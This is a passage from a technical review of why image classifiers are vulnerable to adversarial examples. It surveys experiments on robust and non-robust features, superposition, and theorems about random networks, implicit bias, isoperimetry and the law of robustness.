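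Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage using ten provably robust linear features. After random relabelling, a linear classifier trained on these features alone reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, so leakage could account for a good part of the 63.3%. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which seems to be the restricted ImageNet result. After fixed relabelling, the same method gave 6.81%, which is below chance. The fixed version is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, although Goh's linear features give only a lower bound on leakage.

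The title of the original paper suggests that all adversarial examples exploit features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that do not. The attack has to fool one network, $f$, while ten other networks $f_i$ with the same design keep giving the true label $y$. For a target class $t$ it minimises

$$L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y).$$

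Nakkiran then used the resulting images for fixed relabelling. The table compares them with ordinary PGD at 8/255.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | True label after relabelling | Shifted label after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's attack fooled its target network almost every time, but its perturbations rarely fooled other networks, and a new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing about ordinary photographs. Such examples are bugs of a single network, but they also strengthen the feature account of transfer, as Engstrom and colleagues observe, because the perturbations that did not transfer also contained nothing to learn.

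The PGD row also weakens the claim that a network can prefer fragile features to robust ones even when both are available, for which Engstrom and colleagues cite their 43.7% against 16.2%. In Nakkiran's version, the network followed the visible content more often than the fragile patterns. At an L2 budget of 2.5, it again favoured the fragile patterns, with 33.2% true labels and 27.3% shifted ones. The preference seems to depend on the attack and the training details.

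Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. With pixel values running from about −1 to 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. The cause here is overfitting to noisy labels, so this case falls under the training reading.

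Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training photographs that it misclassified. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these unaltered photographs, with the wrong labels, reached 49.7%. Wallace also used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing. A new network trained on these pictures, with labels such as "8" for a dress, recognised 91.04% of real digits. On this view, the relabelling experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network learns another's behaviour from its labels.

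Engstrom and colleagues reply that they agree, provided that the labels pass on features. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a frog because the background is green. A new network trained on such mistakes would learn that green suggests frogs, which is often true. The stronger objection, that a network can be copied using any inputs it has labelled, does not fit Nakkiran's result. Nakkiran's images also carried the first network's labels, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs.

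The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature has held up less well than the experiment. Nakkiran calls it vacuous, because every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows the problem by adding a robust feature that predicts the label to a fragile one that predicts nothing. The sum is useful, but an attacker can reverse it through the fragile part, so it meets the definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but point out that such sums cannot explain their results. Under fixed relabelling, the robust part would still point to the wrong class, and the new network would fail on ordinary photographs.

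They also deny having made the strong claim. In a footnote to the original paper, they had already allowed for adversarial examples with other causes, and in the reply they add that the dataset need not be solely responsible either. They argue that fixing bugs will not make networks robust while the networks still rely on fragile patterns that predict the label, and Nakkiran's examples are compatible with that.

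### Are the patterns useful for anything else?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected that "useful" had only meant useful for training with labels. They used the matching method to make robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, and trained networks on them without labels. Some networks learned to represent two altered copies of a photograph similarly (contrastive learning), some to fill in hidden patches (masked image modelling), and some to remove noise (diffusion). The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with the accuracy reached after training on ordinary photographs.

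With contrastive learning, robust images gave 79% of the usual accuracy and non-robust images gave 43%. The worst result for non-robust images with any method was 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, non-robust images gave 64.5% of the usual accuracy with labelled training but only 14.1% with diffusion. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

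This counts against the idea that the patterns are there in the data for any learner to find. It does not refute the relabelling experiment, since a pattern can predict a label without helping a network fill in a missing patch. Transfer also depended on the training method. Adversarial examples transferred easily between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. This suggests that training on the same data is often not enough for transfer, which the 2013 experiments had left unresolved.

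Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random relabelling on five collections of small medical images, with a budget of 4/255. The new networks reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Leakage of the kind Goh measured may explain some of this accuracy. Accuracy usually fell to just above chance when the researchers blurred the test images, added noise or changed their contrast, so these patterns can fail even without an attack.

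### Features and bugs in the same attack

Crawford and colleagues replicated the relabelling on CIFAR-10 in 2026 and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. They then measured how many adversarial examples exploit shared features and how many are bugs. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same design but different random starting weights, and averaged the four networks' outputs. If this average changes as much between the original photograph and its adversarial version as it does between ordinary photographs of the two classes, the example scores 1. If the average hardly changes, the score is close to 0 and the example is probably a bug.

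The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1. The last column is for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method for finding weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

| Budget | Standard training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Bugs are common among the weakest attacks on a standard network but almost absent at the usual perturbation budget. SAM removed many of them and raised accuracy against 1/255 attacks from 66.5% to 79.1%, but accuracy against 8/255 attacks stayed below 1%. Manipulating shared features took an average perturbation of 0.013 per pixel value with or without SAM, and 0.051 after adversarial training. Removing bugs therefore helps only against very small perturbations, much as Engstrom and colleagues had predicted.

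Crawford and colleagues' score cannot show where the shared features come from, because the extra networks have the same design and training as the attacked network. But it is consistent with two other tests. Training on examples chosen not to transfer gave only 11.3% accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones. After the small crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training, about 86% of these examples returned to their true label, whereas 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the wrong label.

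In the replication, training on the robustified data gave much less robustness than adversarial training. At 3/255, the network trained on this data had 42.2% robust accuracy, compared with 3.7% after standard training and 83.2% after adversarial training. At 8/255 it had 2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training. Li and colleagues had also found that robustified images gave little protection. They trained networks on such images by four methods, and the least robust network had 0.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

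Li and colleagues took this to mean that robust features are not sufficient for a robust network. Crawford and colleagues instead infer that ordinary training had found fragile features again in images meant to contain only robust ones. If bugs had caused the shortfall, most successful attacks on the network trained with robustified data should have been bugs, but at 8/255 fewer than 10% scored below 0.1. When they used this network to make another robustified set, the images looked more like the non-robust set than the robust one. A robust feature may be made up of many fragile ones, in which case standard training can learn the fragile features without learning the robust one. That makes it hard to blame the data alone, because what counts as a feature also depends on how the network processes the image.

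### Features that share space

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with $n$ units represents an image as a list of $n$ numbers, and each feature $i$ has a direction $\vec f_i$ in that $n$-dimensional space. At most $n$ directions can be at right angles to one another, but a network can store more than $n$ features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works well when few features are active at once, because the interference is small and the network can learn a threshold that removes it.

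An attacker can make the interference large by activating many overlapping features together. If the attack raises each feature $i$ by $\delta_i$, the reading for a target feature changes by

$$\sum_i \delta_i \,\langle \vec f_i, \vec f_{\text{target}}\rangle.$$

When 100 features of equal length share 20 dimensions, two directions typically overlap by about 0.2, even in the best arrangement. An attacker who changes only 99 of the features, by a total L2 distance of $\delta$, can shift the reading of the remaining feature by about $\sqrt{99 \times 0.04}\,\delta \approx 2\delta$ before any threshold applies. Many small contributions add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, but across features instead of pixels.

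Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 input values into 20 units and then reconstruct them. These networks represent more features when non-zero inputs are rarer. They trained 30 networks at different levels of input sparsity and attacked each with one gradient step, a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. In the reverse test, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and in the networks they compared, the standard one had twice as much interference as the robust one.

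This is good causal evidence for the toy networks, with some complications. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs under attack, though Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it. Robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the overlaps must matter as well as the amount. The toy networks also reconstruct their inputs instead of classifying them.

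For real networks, the evidence addresses only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, not whether reducing superposition makes a network more robust. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet-18s that had received different degrees of adversarial training. These autoencoders try to rebuild a layer's output from a few entries in a much longer list of learned features. With the same number of entries allowed, they rebuilt the more robust networks' outputs more accurately, as less superposition would produce. This measure is indirect, though, because adversarial training might simplify a layer's output in other ways. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as the hypothesis predicts, but FGSM attacks raised it only to 128.

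Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a ResNet-18, so they could not measure how much of its fragility superposition causes. The experiments in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), on toy models and vision transformers, show that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

The superposition hypothesis is also compatible with the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a perturbation towards "deer" activates a mixture of useful features that interfere with one another, and that a new network learns from this mixture. If so, the perturbation need not be a pattern typical of deer. However, the new network is trained from scratch, so its features would have to overlap in much the same way as the first network's. They might, because correlations and sparsity in the data shaped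 the overlaps in the models in the 2025 study of interference and made transfer predictable. Gorton and Lewis did not test this explanation of the relabelling experiment.

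## Theorems about random and trained networks

Experiments show that trained networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, but not whether this is inevitable. Theorems can answer that question, but only in settings simple enough to analyse. Some theorems are about common architectures with random weights, and others are about training on artificial data. A few apply to any classifier and rely on assumptions about the images instead.

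### One gradient step on a random network

Training starts from random weights, so a random network shows what a design is like before any data have shaped it. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, analysed a network with one hidden layer of $k$ units:

$$f(x) = \frac{s_1\psi(u_1\cdot x) + \dots + s_k\psi(u_k\cdot x)}{\sqrt k}.$$

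The network classifies $x$ by the sign of $f(x)$, and $\psi$ is the activation function, for example ReLU. Each $u_i$ is a vector of $d$ random numbers with variance $1/d$, and each $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The input has norm $\sqrt d$, so a typical entry has size 1.

The output is a sum of $k$ terms of moderate size with random signs. Such a sum grows like $\sqrt k$, and dividing by $\sqrt k$ leaves a number of about 1. With ReLU units its average square is exactly 1/2, so a typical output is about 0.7. The gradient is

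$$\nabla f(x) = \frac{s_1\psi'(u_1\cdot x)\,u_1 + \dots + s_k\psi'(u_k\cdot x)\,u_k}{\sqrt k}.$$

Each $u_i$ has length close to 1, and about half of the ReLU units are active. Because the signs are random, the squared lengths add up to about $\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{k}{2} = \frac12$, so the gradient is also about 0.7 long. If $f$ were exactly linear around $x$, the nearest input with the opposite answer would be about $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\| \approx 1$ away. That is $1/\sqrt d$ of the input's length, or 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.26% for an ImageNet one.

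The function is not exactly linear, but it doesn't have to be. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, sketch a short argument that tolerates some curvature. Suppose the output has size at most $a$, the gradient at $x$ has length at least $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance $2a/C$ of $x$. The gradient is then at least $2C/3$ long throughout that neighbourhood. An attacker who follows it towards zero for a distance $2a/C$ changes the output by at least

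$$\frac{2C}{3}\times\frac{2a}{C} = \frac{4a}{3} > a,$$

so the sign flips.

Most of each proof shows that the gradient hardly changes. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only when units switch on or off. A step of length 1 rotates an input of 3,072 values by about 1/55 of a radian, which switches only about 0.6% of the units if the attacker picks the direction without looking at the weights. Because a real attacker does look at the weights, Bubeck and colleagues prove the bound for a fine grid of directions and end points at once, then extend it to the points in between.

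They also tested this experimentally. For each network size, they drew 10,000 combinations of random weights and inputs and looked for a gradient step that changed the sign of the output. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and units, they always found one. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way once they were large enough.

### How much depth and width matter

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, started this line of work with networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. Their proof requires the gradient to stay long near the input, but it can vary. Even after ReLUs have switched off a large share of its inputs, a narrowing random layer can produce a change in any direction of its output space from only a moderately larger change in its input. With $t$ layers, the gradient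 near the input therefore has length at least $c^t$ for some constant $c$. The output's magnitude is at most about $\sqrt{\ln d}$, so following the gradient for a distance of $\sqrt{\ln d}/c^t$ changes the network's answer.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, dropped the narrowing condition. Their theorem covers networks with any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another, and again gives an adversarial example at a distance proportional to the input's length divided by $\sqrt d$. The constant of proportionality grows exponentially with depth. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* removed the limit on width by proving near-linearity only along the gradient rather than in every direction.

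Some limit on depth is unavoidable. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a wide enough random ReLU network with at least $d^3$ layers gives almost the same output for every input of a given length. Each wide random layer reduces the angle between two inputs, from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, where

$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta}{\pi} + \Big(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\Big)\cos\theta.$$

Two inputs 90 degrees apart are 71 degrees apart after the first layer and 60 after the second. After enough layers they point the same way, so the network gives every input the same answer. No perturbation can change that answer, but the network is useless. The result shows that the fixed-depth condition is needed, but it has no bearing on real networks, because $d^3$ is about 29 billion layers for CIFAR-10 photographs.

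### Convolutional networks

Image networks are usually convolutional, which makes the analysis harder because every position in the picture shares the same random weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gets around this with rotations. The input has a short list of numbers, called channels, at each position. Applying one rotation to all these lists has the same effect as rotating the random weights of the first layer, and the rotated weights are as likely as the originals. A fixed picture in a random network therefore behaves like a randomly rotated picture in a fixed network.

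If the activation function is odd, meaning that $\psi(-t) = -\psi(t)$, then negating the input negates the output. So, leaving aside outputs of exactly zero, half of the rotated inputs get one answer and half get the other. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all rotations are close to any set that contains half of them, so the original input is probably close to one that gets the other answer. This proof allows any depth and width after the first layer. A second version covers ReLU networks of fixed depth.

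The guarantee depends on the number of channels, though, and a colour photograph has only three. With $q$ channels, where $q$ must be even, the relative distance is at most $\tau/\sqrt{q-2}$ times a factor that is never below $1/\sqrt q$. The probability of failure is at most $2e^{-\tau^2/32}$, which is below 1 only if $\tau$ exceeds 4.7. With four channels, the bound on the perturbation's length is then at least 1.7 times the length of the picture, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for pictures as networks normally receive them.

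Daniely and Mehalel obtained the better distance, about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the input's length for a typical input with $N$ numbers in total, and showed that a single gradient step is enough with a probability of at least 95%. Their result requires a fixed depth, a smooth activation (which excludes ReLU itself) and a number of channels that doesn't grow much from layer to layer. The number of channels must also be at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions, including at the input. Photographs again fit these conditions poorly, because they have three channels and the first layer of an image network usually turns these into many more.

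### What random weights say about trained ones

The predicted distance is close to some measurements on trained networks. The VGG networks' predictions changed when the image was perturbed by about 0.3% of its length, and $1/\sqrt d$ is 0.26% for these images. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, using MNIST images rescaled to a length of 28. Gradient descent usually found an adversarial example within a few units of the original image, and the theorem suggests a distance of order 1.

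The match for VGG may be partly luck, because the theorems leave their constants unspecified. A trained network also differs from a random one, whose outputs mean nothing and whose fragility therefore does no harm. The trained network has learned to separate cats from trucks and could have learned to do so by a wide margin. Vardi and colleagues similarly object that properties of random networks may not hold after training. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether a network trained from a random start stays nearly linear.

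These theorems support a weaker form of the architecture reading than the one defined at the start. They show that most settings of the weights make a network fragile, but not that all do. Because training doesn't choose weights at random, it could still find robust networks even if they are rare.

### Why gradient descent can prefer a fragile network

The theorem by Vardi and colleagues concerns networks after training. Its inputs have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Each has a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and both labels are reasonably common. A robust two-layer ReLU network for such data is easy to write down, with one hidden unit for each example. If the examples are exactly perpendicular, the unit for $x_j$ can compute

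$$\max\big(0,\; 2\,x_j\cdot x/d - 1\big),$$

which is 1 at $x_j$ and 0 at every other example. The threshold of 1 makes the unit ignore small disturbances, so an attacker must move an example by more than $\sqrt d/4$ to change its label.

Gradient descent tends to find something else. Vardi and colleagues study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky establish that once gradient flow fits the data, the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the problem

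$$\min_\theta\; \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

This preference is called the implicit bias of gradient descent because it isn't an explicit term in the loss. For a linear classifier without an offset, it gives the boundary furthest from the examples. In a network with a hidden layer, small weights no longer guarantee a distant boundary.

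A small calculation shows how they come apart. Take 300 perpendicular examples in 1,000 dimensions, half in each class. One shared unit per class is enough to fit them, with weights equal to the sum of that class's examples divided by 1,000. With the weights balanced between the layers, $\frac12\|\theta\|^2$ is about 0.8 for this network and about 300 for the robust one above. Sharing is cheap because every weight serves 150 examples. But it also lets an attacker subtract a little of every positive example and add a little of every negative one. The perturbation

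$$z = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300} y_i x_i$$

has a length of only 1.8 and brings every positive example exactly to the boundary, as adding $z$ does for the negative ones. The robust network withstands anything up to 7.9.

Vardi and colleagues prove that every stationary point of the problem has this weakness, regardless of the network's width or where training started. For $m$ examples, the perturbation has length of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. The perturbation depends only on the training data. The same $z$, with its sign adjusted to the label, works on every example and against every two-layer network that gradient flow might reach. Within this setting, the theorem explains why perturbations transfer between networks and why a single "universal" perturbation can fool one network on many images.

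Real photographs violate the theorem's assumption that inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, because pixel values are never negative and most pictures share much of their overall brightness. Even for exactly perpendicular inputs, the theorem allows at most about a third as many examples as there are input values. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 photographs, the limit is 1,024 examples, while the training set has 50,000. A more general version limits only the number of examples exactly on the margin. In experiments with datasets much larger than the input dimension, the same perturbation still changed almost all the labels. The result is good support for the view that training causes the vulnerability in shallow networks, because a robust network of the same design provably exists and gradient flow does not converge to it.

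### Directions that training never touches

Training can also fail to remove fragility that a network had at initialization. In 2023 Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi studied this in two-layer networks trained on data that lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the input. Daniely cites this work and that of Vardi and colleagues as proof that trained two-layer networks have adversarial examples.

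The gradient formula makes each update to a hidden unit's weights a weighted sum of training inputs, so the update lies in the same subspace as the data. The component of the weights orthogonal to this subspace therefore keeps its random initial value throughout training, and it has no effect on the network's output for the data. If the data fill 100 of 3,072 dimensions, this component holds about 97% of the weights' initial squared length. When an attacker moves an input off the subspace, the network behaves essentially like the original random one. Its gradient is still large, so a short step changes the answer unless training has made the outputs very large.

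Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary also runs just above and below the data, but they attributed the tilt to overfitting. Here the tilt is left over from the random initial weights. A simple remedy is to start with smaller weights or to use weight decay, which shrinks any weights that the data do not maintain. Most training recipes for image networks already include some weight decay, yet the networks are still fragile. Photographs also vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so training does affect the corresponding weights, if only weakly. Leftover randomness may contribute to the fragility of real networks, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

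### Changing the activation

Vardi and colleagues' theorem concerns training examples, whose labels could be arbitrary. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that also classify new examples well, using data that form clusters with little correlation between them. A two-layer ReLU network trained on such data by gradient flow generalises well but is again fragile, although a much more robust classifier exists.

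Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replied that a different activation could reverse the result. They use $K$ tight clusters, each belonging to a positive or negative class, whose centres are perpendicular and have length 1. They argue that a ReLU network learns only the average direction of each class. With 100 clusters, 50 per class, an attacker can start from an image at the centre of a positive cluster, lower its component along each positive centre by 0.01, and raise its component along each negative centre by 0.01. The sum of the components along the positive centres falls from 1 to 0.5, and the sum along the negative centres rises from 0 to 0.5, so the two classes tie. The perturbation's length is only 0.1, or $1/\sqrt K$ in general.

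Their replacement raises the ReLU's output to a power $p$ and divides by the length of the unit's weights:

$$\frac{\max(0,\,w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU response times $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between input and weights. With $p = 3$, a unit that points along the average of 50 clusters responds to any one of them at only 2% of the ReLU level. Training therefore favours aligning each unit with a single cluster. In the example above, the 50 disturbances of 0.01 now contribute $50 \times 0.01^3 = 0.00005$ to the negative side, against 0.97 on the positive side. The resulting classifier withstands perturbations up to about 0.71, which is the most any classifier could achieve because it is half the distance between two centres.

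Min and Vidal prove these robustness figures for classifiers they construct by hand. They conjecture that training finds these classifiers, and support this with a partial analysis and experiments. They also report that shallow networks with the new activation were much more robust than ReLU networks on real datasets.

Photographic classes do contain subclasses, such as breeds of dog, but the data would need about 110,000 perpendicular clusters for $1/\sqrt K$ to reach the 0.3% measured on VGG networks. The result matters more for what it shows about the cause of the vulnerability. With the same loss and data, one change to the architecture alters which solution training tends to reach, so the effects of architecture and training are hard to separate in this setting.

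### Feature compression

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, compare a network with the best possible classifier for the same data, and conclude that the network can have as little as $1/\sqrt d$ of its robustness. A short version of the work, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026), sets out the construction. Take all $2^d$ lists $z$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$, and let the last entry be the label. Then mix the entries with random vectors $a_1, \dots, a_d$ to get the inputs:

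$$x = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + \dots + z_da_d.$$

A linear network that outputs exactly $+1$ or $-1$ on all these inputs can compute only one function, which recovers $z_d$. Moving an input along $a_1, \dots, a_{d-1}$ therefore doesn't change the output, so the shortest attack is at right angles to all of these vectors. The vector $a_d$ is about $\sqrt d$ long, but only its component in that direction affects the output. This component is a single random number of size about 1, so a perturbation of about that length reaches the decision boundary. By contrast, inputs from opposite classes are at least $\alpha\sqrt d$ apart for some constant $\alpha$, so a classifier that picks the nearest known input withstands perturbations up to half that distance.

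Gao and colleagues trained ten networks on such data with $d = 12$ and measured what share of the straight-line distance to the other class an attacker needs to cover. In nine of them the share was between 17% and 60%, close to the predicted 15% to 59%. In the tenth it was 78%, compared with a predicted 7%, but that network did not use the direction the theory assumes.

For linear networks, this proves the architecture reading. Only one linear function fits the data perfectly, so no training method could find a better one. A deep network, however, could imitate the nearest-input rule, and the theorem for nonlinear networks is much weaker. It shows only that, to make a nearby point look like one from another class, an attacker needs at most the part of the difference between the two points that lies in the plane spanned by the gradients of the two class scores. If that plane were random, this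 part would be about $\sqrt{2/d}$ as long as the whole difference, or 2.6% for CIFAR-10 photographs. But the theorem doesn't show that the plane is random. The inequality also holds for a robust classifier, whose gradients would point along the difference, making the part in the plane nearly as long as the whole. For deep networks, the evidence comes from experiments with MNIST and ImageNet, which Gao and colleagues say match the theory.

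The idea goes back to *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019), where Xie, Yi and colleagues pointed out that an MNIST classifier reduces 784 pixel values to ten numbers. Vulnerability depends on which directions a network keeps, not on the reduction alone, since a robust classifier also ends with one label.

### Is every classifier fragile?

Other theorems, including those in two papers from 2018, make no assumption about the classifier. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, by Shafahi and colleagues, covers points spread over shapes such as a high-dimensional sphere or cube. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, covers images that a generative model produces from random numbers.

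The proofs rest on isoperimetry, the principle that a set with a given share of the points must have a large surface. It is easiest to state for inputs whose $d$ entries are independent standard normal numbers. Let $\Phi(a)$ be the chance that one such number is below $a$. If a set of inputs has probability $\Phi(a)$, then the inputs within a distance $t$ of it have probability at least

$$\Phi(a+t).$$

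A set with a flat boundary reaches this minimum exactly, and every other shape exceeds it. Suppose a classifier, of any form and trained in any way, divides the inputs into ten equally common classes. For each class, the other nine together have probability 0.9, which is $\Phi(1.28)$. Inputs more than a distance of 1 from all nine have probability at most $1-\Phi(2.28) = 0.011$, or about a tenth of the class. Nearly nine in ten inputs are therefore within a distance of 1 of an input that the classifier labels differently, while a typical input with 3,072 values has length about 55.

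Photographs do not meet the assumption, because they occupy a tiny part of the space, whereas random numbers spread over all of it. This difference matters for robustness. As Min and Vidal recount, Pal and colleagues proved in 2023 that a robust classifier can exist only if the data concentrate in a small volume. Yang and colleagues found that sampled photographs with different labels are far apart, but this does not refute the theorem, because random inputs are far apart too. In the example above, two random inputs typically lie 78 apart, even though a class boundary passes within 1 of most of them.

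A theorem about all classifiers also applies to human judgement, but people don't change their answer under these perturbations. Daniely and Schacham make much the same point, arguing that the interesting cases are those where some robust classifier exists. Among neural networks, the small certified network on RobustBench provably has no adversarial examples within 8/255 of nearly a third of the test photographs.

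The generative version avoids the objection about volume, because its images can occupy an arbitrarily thin set. But a smooth generator that can produce both cats and trucks must also produce everything in between, so a person might also hesitate over some of the nearby images with another label. How near those images are depends on how quickly the generator's output changes, which has to be measured for each model. In these theorems, the vulnerability comes from the distribution of images, whereas in the data reading a robust rule exists but the examples don't reveal it.

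### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness asks how many weights a network needs. As More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, summarise it, fitting $n$ examples with $d$ input values each by a function that is also smooth takes far more weights than fitting alone, on the order of $nd$. If $p$ is the number of weights and $L$ is the factor by which the network can magnify a change, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

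$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

This assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry and have length about 1, and that the labels contain some noise, which the network also fits.

The proof is a counting argument. Under isoperimetry, a function with a small $L$ is almost constant across the data, so the chance that one fixed function fits $n$ noisy labels is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ weights can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, so for one of them to fit, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$.

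For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. A WideResNet-28-10 has about 36 million weights, so the law requires an $L$ of about 2, and an output of 1 could then withstand a change of half the image's length. VGG-16 has about 138 million weights and was trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, which gives an $L$ of about 37 and a tolerance of 2.7%, compared with a measured tolerance of 0.3%. These comparisons are rough because the law's constants are unknown, but they suggest that size alone does not force networks to be as fragile as they are. Photographs also vary in far fewer than $d$ independent ways, which would relax the requirement further. If a photograph fully determines its label, there is no noise to fit and the law sets no minimum for $L$.

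Wu and colleagues extended the law to data without isoperimetry, where it requires only that $L$ grow at least as fast as $n^{1/d}$. For CIFAR-10 this is $50{,}000^{1/3072} \approx 1.004$, which is no constraint in practice.

Even a smooth fit would guarantee robustness only around the training examples. Bubeck and Sellke called the link to robustness on new examples an open problem, which More and colleagues study. They show that if a network fits its training labels exactly, its worst-case squared error within a distance $\rho$ is larger on new data than on the training data by at least $\sigma^2 - (L\rho)^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $L = 2$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the gap is at least 0.21. With no attacker ($\rho = 0$), the bound is 0.25, so it mostly reflects ordinary overfitting to noise.

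Of the three readings, the law supports the one about architecture, but only in the sense that a network can be too small to be both smooth and accurate on noisy data. The size it gives is necessary but not sufficient. Vardi and colleagues' theorem holds at every width, so in their setting gradient flow still ends at a fragile solution even when the network is large enough to represent a robust one.

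## Measuring the set of images a network accepts as a cat

The theorems that cover every possible classifier assume that images spread through the whole input space, but photographs do not. Salvatore and colleagues apply similar geometry to the set of all inputs that a network confidently puts in a class. They argue that adversarial examples exist because this set fills so much of the space that every picture lies close to it.

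They call the set a perceptual manifold. For a class $c$ and inputs with $D$ values between 0 and 1, it is

$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\},$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives the class. For "cat" this includes many ordinary photographs of cats, because standard networks are often at least 95% confident about photographs they classify correctly. It also includes anything else that gets more than 90%, whatever it looks like to a person.

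### Climbing from noise

To sample the set, Salvatore and colleagues start from a picture whose pixel values are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. They compute the gradient of $\ln p(c \mid x)$ with respect to the pixels, take a step in that direction, and reset any value outside 0 to 1. They repeat this until $p(c \mid x)$ exceeds 90%, then keep the picture and start again from new noise. The procedure resembles PGD without a perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 it failed for only two combinations of network and class.

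They then measure how many directions the samples vary in. The covariance matrix of the samples has $D$ eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, each giving the variance along one of $D$ perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is $6^2/18 = 2$ rather than 3, because one direction has most of the variance. If ten eigenvalues equal 1 and the rest are zero, the ratio is 10. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a soft count of the non-zero eigenvalues, since a very small extra eigenvalue hardly changes it. Raising the other 3,062 eigenvalues from zero to 0.0001 increases the ratio only to 10.6, although the samples then vary in all 3,072 directions.

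| Network | Pixel values | Participation ratio, network's set | Participation ratio, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
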